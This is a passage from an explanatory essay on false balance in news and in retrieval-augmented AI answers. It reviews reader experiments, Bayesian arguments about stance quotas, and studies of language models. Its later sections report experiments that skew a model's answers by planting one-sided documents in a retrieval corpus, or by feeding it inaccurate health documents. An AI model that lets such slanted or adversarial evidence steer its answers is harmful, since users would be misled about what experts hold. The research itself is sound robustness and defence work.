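Jones praised the BBC's science coverage overall, and researchers at Imperial College London found no significant factual errors in the output they analysed. He mainly criticised the BBC for applying its impartiality rules too rigidly. He parodied the result as a discussion in which a mathematician finds that 2 + 2 = 4, an opponent insists on 5, and the presenter concludes that the answer is something like 4.5. In 2010, for example, a radio programme followed a report on genetically modified potatoes with a studio interview in which a campaigner made a series of inaccurate claims that nobody challenged. The campaigner also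 had more airtime than the scientist and the BBC's own correspondent.

The Trust agreed that programme makers should not give equal weight to opinion and evidence, but did not want them to exclude critical opinion. The BBC had already added a "due weight" requirement to its guidelines in 2010. After the review, it agreed to appoint a science editor for BBC News and to train staff in how impartiality applies to science.

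The BBC's practice changed slowly. *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’* (Ponsford, 2014) reported Jones's view that BBC News was still making the same mistakes three years later. In August 2017 Lord Lawson, a former chancellor who chaired a climate-sceptic lobby group, made false claims about climate change on Radio 4's *Today* programme. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, ruled in 2018 that the programme had not challenged him enough. *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change* (Hickman, 2018) revealed that in September 2018 the BBC sent its journalists a four-page briefing, which told them "you do not need a ‘denier’ to balance the debate".

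Poynter (2020), an American journalism institute, later reported that the BBC had stopped giving deniers space, but the briefing still allowed them to appear occasionally if a knowledgeable interviewer challenged them. Sceptics could also debate how fast the climate would change or what policies governments should adopt, as long as journalists made clear whom each guest represented and whether they spoke with scientific authority.

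The BBC's current guidelines took effect on 1 September 2025. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reports that they base impartiality on "good judgement" rather than a "mathematical formula". The guidelines require only "due" impartiality, meaning impartiality that is adequate and appropriate to the programme. Ofcom's *Broadcast Code Section 5*, which applies to British broadcasters more widely, uses the same standard and makes clear that due impartiality does not require equal time.

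Ofcom also treats some matters as settled, according to its former director of standards, Chris Banatvala. In an interview for Documentary's *What Is British Impartiality?* (2025), he gave human-caused warming as an example of a fact that needs no counter-claim. He added that Ofcom does not time speakers, because five minutes of tough questioning can be more impartial than ten minutes of gentle conversation.

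### How balanced articles affect readers

Experiments can separate the effect of balance from that of other news coverage. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four articles. Three discussed a link between vaccines and autism, with claims on both sides, only claims for it, or only claims against it. The fourth was about something else. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

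A companion paper, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), tested the same four kinds of article on 320 undergraduates. Readers of the balanced version were less certain that vaccines are safe and less likely to say they would vaccinate any future children. Students' answers about hypothetical children are only a rough guide to what parents do, but this result covers more than beliefs about experts.

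Koehler (2016) points out in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* that other early experiments had mixed results. In 2004 Corbett and Durfee found that readers changed their view of how certain the science was when an article about one study also mentioned others with opposite results. Adding comments from a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect. In 2012 Jensen and Hurley gave people pairs of news articles that either agreed or disagreed. The disagreeing pair made readers see more uncertainty on one issue and less on another. Their design was the most like a retrieved evidence set, since each reader had to combine separate documents, and it produced the least consistent results.

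In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) asked participants chosen to resemble the US population to estimate the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming. A control group of 142 people, who read nothing beforehand, gave an average estimate of 68.9%. Another 145 people first read a balanced mock news article, in which mainstream scientists presented their research and contrarian scientists then rejected it. Their average estimate was 63.5%.

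This difference of 5.4 points was statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.046, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the article had no effect). It amounts to about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual answers vary. The article had no significant effect on the five other outcomes:

- acceptance of human-caused warming
- the share of climate trends that people attributed to human activity
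- trust in climate scientists
- trust in contrarian scientists
- support for climate policies

Cook and colleagues note that McCright and colleagues, in a similar experiment, did find lower acceptance of climate change and less support for cutting emissions. The evidence that balanced reporting changes people's own views is therefore weaker than the evidence that it changes what they think experts believe.

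People in the control group, who had read no article, were already 28 points below the true figure of about 97%, and the article widened the gap by only 5 points. A single balanced article evidently explains little of the public's error. Years of such articles might explain more, but this experiment could not test that.

### When readers know the exact split

Dixon and Clarke's readers had only one article to go on, so one could object that they drew a natural conclusion from it and that balance did not really mislead them. Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, designed experiments that meet this objection by showing every participant exactly how a group of experts had divided. Some participants also read one comment from each side, and they knew that Koehler had chosen the comments that way.

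In the economics experiment, 393 people recruited online each considered one of four statements that a panel of leading American economists had voted on. The panel largely agreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars (93% agreed, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed) and that surge pricing for taxis benefits consumers (86%, 10% and 4%). The panel was much more divided over whether automation was holding down wages (40%, 35% and 24%) and whether a higher minimum wage would reduce the number of jobs for low-skilled workers (38%, 27% and 36%).

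All participants saw the percentages in a table. Those in the "balance" group also read two real comments from panel members, each a sentence or two long. The dissent could be very mild. For example, the economist who disagreed about surge pricing conceded that it was "probably a good policy".

Koehler then tested whether the comments blurred the contrast between the high-agreement and low-agreement statements:

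| Question | Correct answer for the carbon tax | Did the comments blur the contrast? |
|---|---|---|
| How much do the experts agree, from 1 to 7? | No single answer | Yes (p ≤ 0.001) |
| What is the chance that two random panel members share an opinion? | 87% | Yes (p = 0.033) |
| How many of 20 similar experts would agree with the statement? | About 19 | Not significantly (p = 0.107) |
| Is there enough agreement to guide government policy, from 1 to 5? | No single answer | Yes (p = 0.006) |

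(The 87% comes from squaring and adding the three shares: 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² = 0.868.)

When Koehler combined the first three questions, the comments had a clear but modest effect, accounting for about 3% of the variation in answers left after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. Most of the effect came from the high-agreement statements, where the comments made the experts seem less united. They made little difference on the divided statements.

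The question without a significant effect was also the easiest to answer from the table, since it only required calculating 93% of 20. Perhaps opposing comments distort a general impression of agreement more than they distort a calculation, but a p-value of 0.107 does not rule out an effect on that question.

Putting the table before or after the comments did not change perceived agreement, and neither did swapping the comments. But the order of the comments did affect answers to the policy question, which averaged 3.25 out of 5 when the supporting comment came first and 2.87 when the dissenting comment came first.

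Koehler also ran three experiments with films. Participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten unnamed films had received, and estimated its overall score on a review website. Critics had mostly liked five of the films and were lukewarm or divided about the others. One group also read excerpts from the most positive and the most negative review of each film, labelled as such. In all three experiments, this group distinguished less sharply between the well-reviewed films and the others, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The difference was largest in the experiment that had participants rate each excerpt to make them pay attention to it.

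The effect on raw scores could be tiny. In the first experiment, the average gap between good and mediocre films was 35.4 points out of 100 without the excerpts and 34.3 with them. Estimates were significantly less accurate only in that experiment. Koehler also excluded participants whose ratings barely separated the two kinds of film, so he selected people partly on the outcome he was measuring. This matters because two of the three results were just below the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.048 and 0.046).

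The third film experiment included a group that read two typical review excerpts instead of two extreme, opposing ones. Koehler asked all participants how much the critics had agreed. The average rating was 2.53 with opposing excerpts, 3.63 with no excerpts and 4.48 with typical ones. Two short excerpts could therefore raise perceived agreement as well as lower it, even when participants also saw a full count of the reviews. However, the question was about the review information in front of them, so some participants may have been describing only the excerpts.

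### From news stories to evidence sets

These experiments apply most directly to a RAG system's written answer, because a person reads it. If a language model turns a 5–5 evidence set into one paragraph for each side, the user reads something much like Dixon and Clarke's balanced article. The most likely harm is that the user will underestimate how much experts agree. Koehler's results suggest this can happen even when the answer also gives the correct percentage.

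A stance quota in retrieval could also bring back equal time before the model writes anything, even though newspapers have largely given it up on the human causes of climate change. McAllister and colleagues' sample contained 2,397 accurate articles and 113 that denied or played down human causes, a ratio of about 21 to 1. Only 5.6% of the articles in the sample were themselves falsely balanced. If a retrieval system searched that sample with a quota of five slots for each side, it would return an evenly divided set.

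The size of the human effects does not carry over to language models, and only experiments on models can show how they respond. Koehler's participants earned 25 cents each, and people tend to give vivid comments more weight than statistics. A language model might apply the 93% figure regardless of the comments, or it might not use the figure at all. It may also have learned about the 97% consensus on climate change in training, whereas Cook and colleagues' control group estimated it to be far lower.

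A list of documents also lacks some of the safeguards of a good news story. A reporter can include a dissenting view and still make clear which side has the evidence, as in the 35% of stories that Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. The BBC relies on an interviewer to challenge a contrarian guest. A retrieved document has no interviewer, so a false claim in it goes unanswered unless another document in the set or the model's answer addresses it.

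None of these experiments compared equal shares with proportional ones. Koehler suggested testing whether people's judgements improve when they see several comments in proportion to each view's support among experts, but he did not run that test. His results count against giving two sides equal space when experts overwhelmingly favour one, but they do not show that a 9–1 or 10–0 set would give readers a more accurate picture.

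## Why can a set of true documents mislead when its mix is fixed in advance?

Whether ten documents that all take one side give a more accurate picture than ten split evenly between two sides depends on how somebody chose them. The mix of stances is evidence about how experts divide only if a different division would probably have produced a different mix. A quota for each stance breaks that connection, and so does selective retrieval, even when every document is true.

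### When the mix carries no information

Suppose a reader knows that experts are split either 50–50 between positions A and B ("divided") or 97–3 in favour of A ("consensus"), but has no idea which. The reader receives ten documents, each taking one side, and wants to know which state is more likely.

Bayes' rule gives the answer. It is easiest to use with odds, where 3 to 1 means that one state is three times as likely as the other:

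odds of "divided" after seeing the set = odds before × (chance of this set if divided ÷ chance of this set if consensus)

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. If the set is a hundred times more likely under "divided" than under "consensus", the odds of "divided" rise a hundredfold. If the set is equally likely under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

A system with a quota of five documents per side returns a 5–5 set when experts are divided. It returns the same set when there is a consensus, as long as the few experts who hold B have written five documents between them. The chance of this set is 1 in both states, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1 = 1. A system that always picks ten documents for A, perhaps because its owner profits when people believe A, returns a 10–0 set in both states, so the ratio is again 1. The reader learns nothing from either mix about how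 experts divide.

Fixing the mix in advance removes only the information a reader might hope to get by counting the documents on each side. The contents can still be informative, and someone able to judge the methods of clinical trials could learn a great deal from reading five trials on each side.

### A reader who assumes a random draw

A reader who does not know the rule may take the ten documents for a fair sample. To see what follows, imagine that each slot goes to an expert picked at random, who supplies one document. If a share p of experts holds A, the binomial formula gives the chance of getting exactly k documents for A:

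chance = (number of ways to place k documents in ten slots) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

There are 252 ways to place five documents in ten slots. For a 5–5 set, the two chances are:

- if divided: 252 × 0.5⁵ × 0.5⁵ = 0.246
- if consensus: 252 × 0.97⁵ × 0.03⁵ = 0.00000526

Dividing 0.246 by 0.00000526 gives about 47,000, so the set appears to favour "divided" by 47,000 to 1. Even a reader who began 99% sure of a consensus would end up favouring "divided" by about 470 to 1.

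There is only one way to fill all ten slots with documents for A. A 10–0 set has a chance of 0.97¹⁰ = 0.737 under a consensus and 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098 if experts are divided, so it appears to favour "consensus" by about 755 to 1. The same formula covers the mixes in between:

| Set (A–B) | Chance if divided | Chance if consensus | What a random draw would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 24.6% | 0.0005% | Divided, by about 47,000 to 1 |
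| 7–3 | 11.7% | 0.26% | Divided, by about 45 to 1 |
| 9–1 | 1.0% | 22.8% | Consensus, by about 23 to 1 |
| 10–0 | 0.1% | 73.7% | Consensus, by about 755 to 1 |

These odds are correct for a random draw, but if somebody fixed the mix beforehand, the correct ratio in every row is 1, because the mix would have been the same whatever experts thought. Readers therefore make the same mistake with the equal 5–5 quota and the one-sided 10–0 rule when they treat the mix as evidence of expert opinion. The quota misleads them when there is a consensus, and the 10–0 rule misleads them when there isn't one.

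47,000 is larger than 755 because documents for B would be very rare in a random draw if only 3% of experts held that view, so the comparison doesn't show that equal shares are the worse rule. With a weaker consensus of 80–20, a 5–5 set would favour "divided" by only 9 to 1, while a 10–0 set would favour "consensus" by 110 to 1.

The formula also assumes that the documents are independent, since it multiplies ten chances, but real documents share authors, data and press releases. If all ten documents in a 10–0 set repeated one expert's opinion, the reader would in effect have only one document, and the ratio would fall from 755 to 0.97 ÷ 0.5, or about 2. With one expert behind each half of a 5–5 set, the ratio would be about 9. The large figures show the direction of the error, but they are not estimates of what real people come to believe.

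Quotas used in practice can be less rigid than this one. Yang and colleagues use a quota of two documents for, two against and one neutral. If the candidate pool lacks a stance, their program looks further down the ranking, as far as 50th place, and if it still finds too few, it fills the gap by rank. A severe shortage of one stance therefore shows up in the mix. If the 50 documents were a random draw from the experts, ignoring neutral documents, they would include at least two for B about 44% of the time under a 97–3 consensus, and almost always if experts were divided. A full quota would then favour "divided" by a little over 2 to 1, but a reader who mistook the four documents for a random draw would put the odds at 74 to 1.

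### Learning from paired reports

*The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall, 2023) simulates readers who make this kind of mistake. In its model, the severity of events such as hurricane seasons varies around a true average. A journalist reports some or all of the events, and readers treat the reports as typical and use Bayes' rule to estimate the average and the spread. When the journalist reported every event accurately, readers' estimates were close to the truth.

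In the model, a "fair" journalist reports events in pairs, waiting after a severe season for a mild one to present with it. The line between severe and mild is what society considers normal, which may be out of date. Every report is true, but pairing pulls readers' estimates towards that supposed normal, and the error grows as the true average moves away from it.

One of their settings is close to the 97–3 case. If the true average is two standard deviations above the supposed normal value, about 98% of seasons fall on the severe side. Severe seasons then average 2.06 standard deviations above that value and mild ones 0.37 below it, so someone who sees equal numbers of each will estimate an average of about 0.84 above it instead of 2.

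Pairing helped when journalists also exaggerated events or reported only extreme ones. In those cases readers' estimates moved too far from the normal value, and pairing pulled them back. Across all the settings Mohseni and colleagues tried, fair reporting was associated with smaller errors in the estimated average, although it also tended to make readers think that events vary more than they do. These results are a reasonable argument for a stance quota when the ranking is already badly slanted. But the improvement comes from one distortion offsetting another, and a fixed quota does not adjust to the size of the slant.

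Mohseni and colleagues also simulated readers with confirmation bias, who tend to ignore reports far from what they expect. Fair reporting could polarise these readers, because it gave each camp plenty of true reports to accept.

It also matters who sets the dividing line between the two sides. In the simulation, a mistaken idea of what is normal makes paired reports more misleading, which can reinforce the mistake. In a retrieval system, the wording of the claim sets the line in a similar way. An equal quota for "the climate is warming" gives the same number of slots to documents that support the claim and documents that dispute it, though few scientists would consider it worth arguing about.

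### When both sides can pay for an expert

In the cases so far, the reader has misunderstood how the documents were chosen. Shapiro (2014), in *Special Interests and the Media*, studied what happens when the audience understands the process perfectly but people with a stake in the outcome can influence it.

In his model, a voter has to choose a policy, and the best choice depends on a scientific fact. Experts are either unanimous and correct or evenly divided. Two interest groups want the voter to believe opposite things. Each learns how experts divide and decides whether to pay an expert to speak for it. The journalist then follows a routine:

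1. Ask one expert, picked at random, for an opinion.
2. Ask the interest group on the other side for a comment.
3. If that group has an expert, report both opinions. If it has none, report only the first.

Hiring an expert costs more when the profession is united against the group, because an expert who takes the job loses standing among colleagues and wants to be paid for that loss. Let H be the cost of getting one opposing comment into print when experts are united against the group, and L the lower cost when they are divided. A cost of 1 equals what the group would gain by moving the voter from the group's least preferred policy to its most preferred.

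The last factor is how often science settles such questions. Suppose a random expert is right 95% of the time, which in this model means that experts are unanimous on 90% of questions and divided on 10%. If neither group hires anyone, the voter believes the random expert with 95% confidence. The group that this expert contradicts could raise belief in its own position from 5% to 50% by hiring an opposing expert, a gain of 0.45. If L is less than 0.45, groups will hire whenever experts are divided.

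Because these groups hire, a report now goes unanswered only when experts are unanimous. An unanswered report therefore makes the voter certain, which raises the gain from answering it to 0.5. If H is also below 0.5, groups will hire even when all the experts disagree with them. Every report then presents both sides, so the voter learns nothing from them.

| What the groups do | When this can happen | What the voter learns | Average squared error |
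|---|---|---|---|
| Hire only when experts are divided | H ≥ 0.5 ≥ L | How experts divide | 0.025 |
| Never hire | L ≥ 0.45 | One random expert's opinion | 0.0475 |
| Always hire | H ≤ 0.5 | Nothing | 0.25 |

If H is below 0.5 and L is below 0.45, the voter learns nothing in any possible outcome. Higher stakes make this more likely because hiring then costs little compared with what a group could win. A higher chance of consensus also makes it more likely, because an opposing comment then changes belief more. If a random expert were right only 60% of the time, such a comment would raise belief in a group's position only from 40% to 50%, and few groups would pay much for that. Shapiro concludes that the public would be better informed about climate change if the science were more ambiguous.

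Competition between interest groups can also inform voters. In the first row of the table, hiring experts to contradict a united profession is too expensive, so a two-sided report appears only when experts are divided. Shapiro considers informative reporting the typical case, since most scientific findings involve low or moderate stakes and many experts are reluctant to contradict a consensus. His example is the damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans. CFC manufacturers ran a publicity campaign in the 1970s, but substitutes were cheap, and academic and government voices seem to have dominated. Consumers quickly switched to other sprays, and the United States banned non-essential uses before the end of the decade.

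The breakdown requires rival interest groups. With only one group, there is always an outcome in which the voter learns something. A partisan journalist can also be more informative than a balanced one. Suppose everyone knows that a journalist wants people to believe A. If the randomly chosen expert supports A, the journalist has no reason to ask for a second opinion, so readers can infer from a report with both sides that the randomly chosen expert supported B.

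Shapiro's evidence is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it. In American survey data, daily newspaper readers were 18 percentage points more likely than other people to know which party controlled the House of Representatives. They were only slightly more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming, a difference that was not statistically significant. Uninformative climate reporting would produce this pattern, but people may also answer climate questions according to their politics. Shapiro found the same pattern among Republicans, Democrats and independents, which makes a partisan explanation less likely but doesn't rule out others.

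In the model, a two-sided report is informative only if opposing comments are hard to obtain when experts agree. A stance quota that accepts any document on the topic removes most of that difficulty, because an interest group can cheaply publish a web page whether or not experts agree. A quota that accepted only research by recognised experts would preserve more of the difficulty, but even that might not be enough when the stakes are high. According to Shapiro, the *New York Times* routinely quoted tobacco industry representatives on smoking and cancer until 1979.

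### What readers infer from two opposing quotes

Audiences rarely calculate odds, and philosophers of language offer an account of how balance misleads them that doesn't assume they do. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) begins with a 2018 BBC local radio debate on the question "Is climate change real?". The Green Party campaigner Rupert Read refused to appear opposite a climate change denier, so the BBC found a replacement and broadcast the debate.

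Terzian argues that such a programme gives listeners evidence about the state of the evidence, which philosophers call higher-order evidence. A respected broadcaster suggests that the denier is credible by inviting him. If two credible people disagree, the most likely explanation is that the facts don't yet settle the matter. A listener who cannot assess climate research may have little other evidence, so suspending judgement may be a rational response to what they have heard, even though it is a mistake about the climate.

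Suppose two art historians disagree over whether a famous artist painted a certain picture, and a newspaper reporter quotes both but leaves out that one relied on a method nearly all art historians reject. The story would look the same if both had used sound methods, so the reader can't tell whether the dispute has any substance.

The suggestion of comparable support comes from what the philosopher Paul Grice called implicature, which is something a listener infers from an utterance although the speaker never said it. Grice observed that people assume a speaker is being relevant and giving as much information as the listener needs, and no more. Terzian imagines a news network reporting that one person said climate change is real and another said it isn't. They can't both be right, so quoting both seems excessive unless the network has a reason. One listener, Pat, decides that both sides must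 have something worthwhile to say. Another, Qat, decides that experts must still disagree.

The network might have had a different reason, such as showing that the second speaker is unreliable, but only listeners who already know that the science is settled will understand the report that way. Terzian therefore classes Pat's and Qat's conclusions as audience-implicatures, the philosopher Jennifer Saul's term for meanings that an audience reasonably finds in an utterance even if the speaker did not intend them. Terzian still blames the network because it could have foreseen these conclusions. Someone who builds a stance quota into a search product is in a similar position, particularly after decades of published criticism of false balance.

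A balanced report supports the conclusion that both sides are credible enough to take seriously and that the question is open. This is weaker than inferring an exactly even split, which Terzian does not claim listeners do. The weaker conclusion probably describes real readers better than odds of 47,000 to 1, but it is still wrong to consider a question open when experts have settled it.

Terzian draws on *Epistemic Norms and 'He Said/She Said' Reporting* (Simion, 2016), which is about when reporters may quote two sides without further comment. Simion's main example is Sarah Palin's false claim in August 2009 that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide who deserved care. More than 60% of mainstream American outlets simply set the claim beside a denial from Obama's side. In a poll a month later, 30% of respondents believed the claim, and the share was higher among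 people who said they were following the debate very closely.

According to Simion, the audience of a news report is entitled to assume that the quotes help to show whether the claim is true and that the reporter has nothing better to offer in the time available. In the Palin case, both assumptions would be false for any reporter who had time to read the legislation. Palin and Obama's staff had strong reasons to say what they said whether or not it was true, so their statements did little to show who was right. The reporter could have settled the matter by checking the text.

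Simion makes an exception for urgent news. If an engineer calls to say that a busy bridge is about to collapse, and the only other bridge expert in town disagrees, the reporter should broadcast both opinions immediately. The reporter may still deserve blame for not cultivating better sources, or the news outlet's owner for not hiring enough staff. The argument covers only factual claims, so it doesn't rule out reporting two sides of a moral question without settling it.

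Retrieval systems are rarely in the position of the reporter with the bridge. If the corpus contains the text of a law or a systematic review, a search can usually find it in seconds. If the system quotes two interested parties instead, readers may make the same false assumption that nothing better was available. If the corpus contains nothing better, quoting both parties and saying so would meet Simion's standard.

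### Can an informed reader discount the quota?

One might object that a fixed mix misleads only readers who don't know the rule. A designer could tell users that the system always retrieves equal numbers of documents for and against a claim.

The objection is logically right. A reader who knows about the quota should use a likelihood ratio of 1 and draw no conclusion from the mix. This prevents a false belief but doesn't tell the reader how experts divide. Shapiro's voter, who knows exactly how the journalist works, isn't fooled but learns nothing. The reader needs another source for that information, such as a weight statement (a sentence or label that gives the distribution of evidence or expert opinion). Even that may not fully cancel the impression that balance creates, since opposing comments made Koehler's participants see less agreement even when they had an exact count of the experts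 in front of them.

There is also good evidence that many people fail to correct for a selection rule even when they know it. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the side the participant guessed, plus some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

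In one round, most participants saw four numbers, 130, 130, 150 and 70, which average 120. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the average of all six was 103.3. The median answer was 110. In a comparison group that also saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, the median was 103, so arithmetic was not the main problem.

Across three versions of the experiment with 224 participants, about a third reasoned roughly correctly. Another 51 people mostly answered as if the hidden numbers did not exist, and the rest were in between or inconsistent. Feedback on earlier rounds did not help, and harder arithmetic made the neglect worse. A short on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers reduced the neglect by about half. Enke concludes that many people never think of the missing information.

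*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) provides the best support for the objection. Students guessed whether an urn contained 10%, 40% or 60% red balls, each equally likely. In each round the computer drew five balls, showed every red one, and showed each blue one with a probability of only 10%. The 62 students who knew this rule guessed 60% red in 31.3% of cases, close to the correct rate of one third. The figure was 53.1% for another 62 who knew only that some draws were hidden, and 56.6% for a third group of 62 who were not told that anything was hidden. All three groups were about equally confident.

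A general warning therefore made little difference, while an exact and simple rule made a large one. Instead of warning that "results may not be representative", a retrieval system could tell users that "this system shows five documents for each side, however strong the evidence", which is an exact rule and about as simple as the one for the urn. This might work, although many of Enke's participants ignored what their own exact rule implied. López-Pérez and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of the problem matters, and reading ten documents on a medical question is harder than counting balls.

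*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people could learn from others' results. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models two rival advocates who choose which evidence to disclose to someone who averages whatever is disclosed. It notes, however, that people in experiments show some scepticism, though too little. Language models may have a similar weakness. In *AutoDiscovery* (2025), showing GPT-4o 25 facts for a claim and 25 against it cut the model's confidence from 0.96 to 0.51.

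In the urn experiment, the number of red balls on the screen still depended on what was in the urn, so students who knew the rule could work backwards to the truth. With a stance quota, a reader who knows that the system always returns five documents for each side can't work backwards from the count, because it would be five and five whatever experts believed.

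## How do language models respond to balanced and lopsided evidence?

The mix of retrieved documents can substantially change a language model's answer to a contested question. Even on health questions with known answers, one misleading document can make a model wrong more often than right.

### Two for, two against, one neutral

Yang and colleagues tested a stance quota on 210 questions about 42 contested topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control over the counter. They slanted the corpus by adding true but one-sided documents, all in favour of the position in one version and all against it in another. With the most slanting, the added documents averaged 18.9% of those arguing for or against each topic. The system then picked five documents per question, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an answer of three to five sentences. They told it to use only those documents and not to refuse,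 which probably made its answers depend more on the evidence set than an ordinary chatbot's would.

Another model, GPT-5 mini, labelled each answer as supporting the position, neutral or opposing it. The stance score comes from these labels:

stance score = (supporting answers − opposing answers) ÷ all answers counted

The score runs from −1 to +1. If 55 of 100 answers are supportive, 27 neutral and 18 opposed, the score is (55 − 18) ÷ 100 = +0.37. Refusals don't count, because treating them as neutral would make a model that refused to answer look balanced.

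With the original corpus and a plain relevance ranking, the score was +0.043. When the additions made up 6.4% of the documents, the score was +0.115 in one version and −0.129 in the other. At 18.9%, the scores were +0.373 and −0.325.

The remedy had two parts. One was a quota of two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral. The other was a short instruction warning the model that the documents might be unbalanced and asking it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. Yang and colleagues tested the parts together and separately, and compared the quota with other ways of choosing five documents. These are the scores at the highest level:

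| Choice of five documents | Corpus slanted in favour | Corpus slanted against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by relevance | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five, plus the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Random five from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Quota, plus the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The quota did most of the work. An instruction on its own cannot supply arguments that the evidence set lacks.

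MMR, which penalises similarity to documents already chosen, came second. It did clearly worse than the quota when the corpus leaned against the position, but when the corpus leaned in favour, the gap was small enough to be chance. MMR selected slightly fewer planted documents than the quota (1.05 per question against 1.18 in one version, and 0.90 against 0.99 in the other). Screening out planted documents is therefore not enough to balance a set, because the genuine documents that remain can also lean to one side.

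The results were similar with models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot. Without the remedy, their scores ranged from +0.318 to +0.495 in one version and from −0.095 to −0.424 in the other. With both parts of the remedy, every score was between −0.034 and +0.063.

How well the quota works depends on how accurately the program labels the documents. At least one of the five documents had the wrong label for 30.5% of the questions in one version and 23.3% in the other. One question was about electronic voting machines, and two documents defended the machines by attacking online voting. The program labelled both as opposed because of their hostile tone, so they filled the two opposing slots. The model received four documents in favour of the machines, one neutral document and none against.

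Yang and colleagues also tried the full remedy on the original corpus, with nothing added. GPT-5.4 rated the answers on a five-point scale without being told which system produced them. Its average rating for coverage of the relevant arguments rose from 4.00 to 4.51. Relevance ratings rose a little, while ratings for accuracy and support from the sources hardly changed. Two people who rated 49 pairs of answers for coverage also preferred the remedy, by 0.35 and 0.43 points. This is good evidence that balancing can improve answers to contested questions even without manipulation, although the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the quota and the instruction.

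### What a score of zero rewards

In this experiment, Yang and colleagues counted a stance score near zero as success. That target is reasonable for their questions, which they chose because none has a single widely accepted answer. It is still the equal-share standard, but it applies to answers instead of documents.

The score is also an average over many questions. A low score shows that the system has no overall lean, but many of its answers could still be one-sided. For example, the score would be zero if 105 answers argued firmly for a position and 105 argued firmly against it, just as it would if all 210 were neutral.

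On settled questions, aiming for zero would be a mistake. Suppose all 210 questions were about claims that research has refuted, such as a link between vaccines and autism. A system that answered every one correctly would score −1. If a quota led it to call the evidence mixed on half of them, its score would rise to −0.5. Yang and colleagues' main measure is the reduction in distance from zero, so this change would count as an improvement of 0.5, and a system that called the evidence mixed every time would get the ideal score of zero.

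The quota applies whether or not a question is settled. As a safeguard, the instruction calls for a balanced answer only "if the question is genuinely contested". But the model must then determine whether it is contested, and evenly split evidence is little help with that.

### One argument against three

Yang and colleagues always gave the model five documents. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, varied the mix more systematically. They took 107 disputed issues, with human-written arguments for each side, from ProCon, a debate website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica that Yang and colleagues also used. A model saw no arguments, arguments for one side only, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers, and then had to choose between two positions. They tested each arrangement with six neutral wordings, repeating each wording 15 times. They ran five models on all 107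 issues, and four more on the ten on which the first five disagreed most.

On average, answers moved towards the side with more arguments, and further when the imbalance was larger. The pattern was much less regular on individual issues. On whether to take down historic statues, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split when given no arguments. With three arguments for removal and one against, it chose removal 93.3% of the time. With one for and three against, it opposed removal only 59.4% of the time.

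The most extreme case concerned the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. When Llama 3.1 405B received only arguments against the law, it opposed the law in 100% of its answers. That share fell to 6.7% when one argument was in favour, even though three quarters of the arguments were still against it. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue where a single contrary argument moved the answers by more than 50 percentage points.

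The argument for the law may have been unusually strong. Llama may also have leaned towards the law from training, so that one supporting argument was enough to restore its usual answer. Many models started with firm positions. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of the answers given without any arguments were on one side.

The forced choice may exaggerate these swings. A model that slightly favours one position may choose it nearly every time, so a small change in its leaning can reverse almost all its answers. In a free-form reply, the same argument might add only a sentence. Even so, the Llama result matters for anyone who allots slots to positions proportionally, because an evidence set split 75–25 does not guarantee an answer with a similar emphasis.

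Balanced evidence also made Claude Opus 4 more willing to pick a side, which someone supplying it in the hope of a neutral answer might not expect. Without arguments, the model refused to take a position on gun control in 83.3% of trials and on reparations for slavery in 74.4%. These refusals disappeared once it had arguments to read, even when each side had the same number.

Triedman and Shmatikov call a model open-minded if it changes its answers in this way, and they take no view on how open-minded a model should be. The issues they study are matters of opinion, so no answer counts as wrong.

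### When there is a correct answer

For questions with known answers, the best evidence comes from Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They used 49 questions about whether a treatment works, 22 about COVID-19 and the rest about other health topics, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Expert assessors had already sorted web documents on each question by whether they agreed with or contradicted the medical consensus.

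The main experiment gave a model one document at a time. These are the results for GPT-4.1 when the question was neutrally worded:

| Document supplied | Correct answers, COVID-19 | Correct answers, other health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| One accurate document | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| One inaccurate document | 70.3% | 37.7% |

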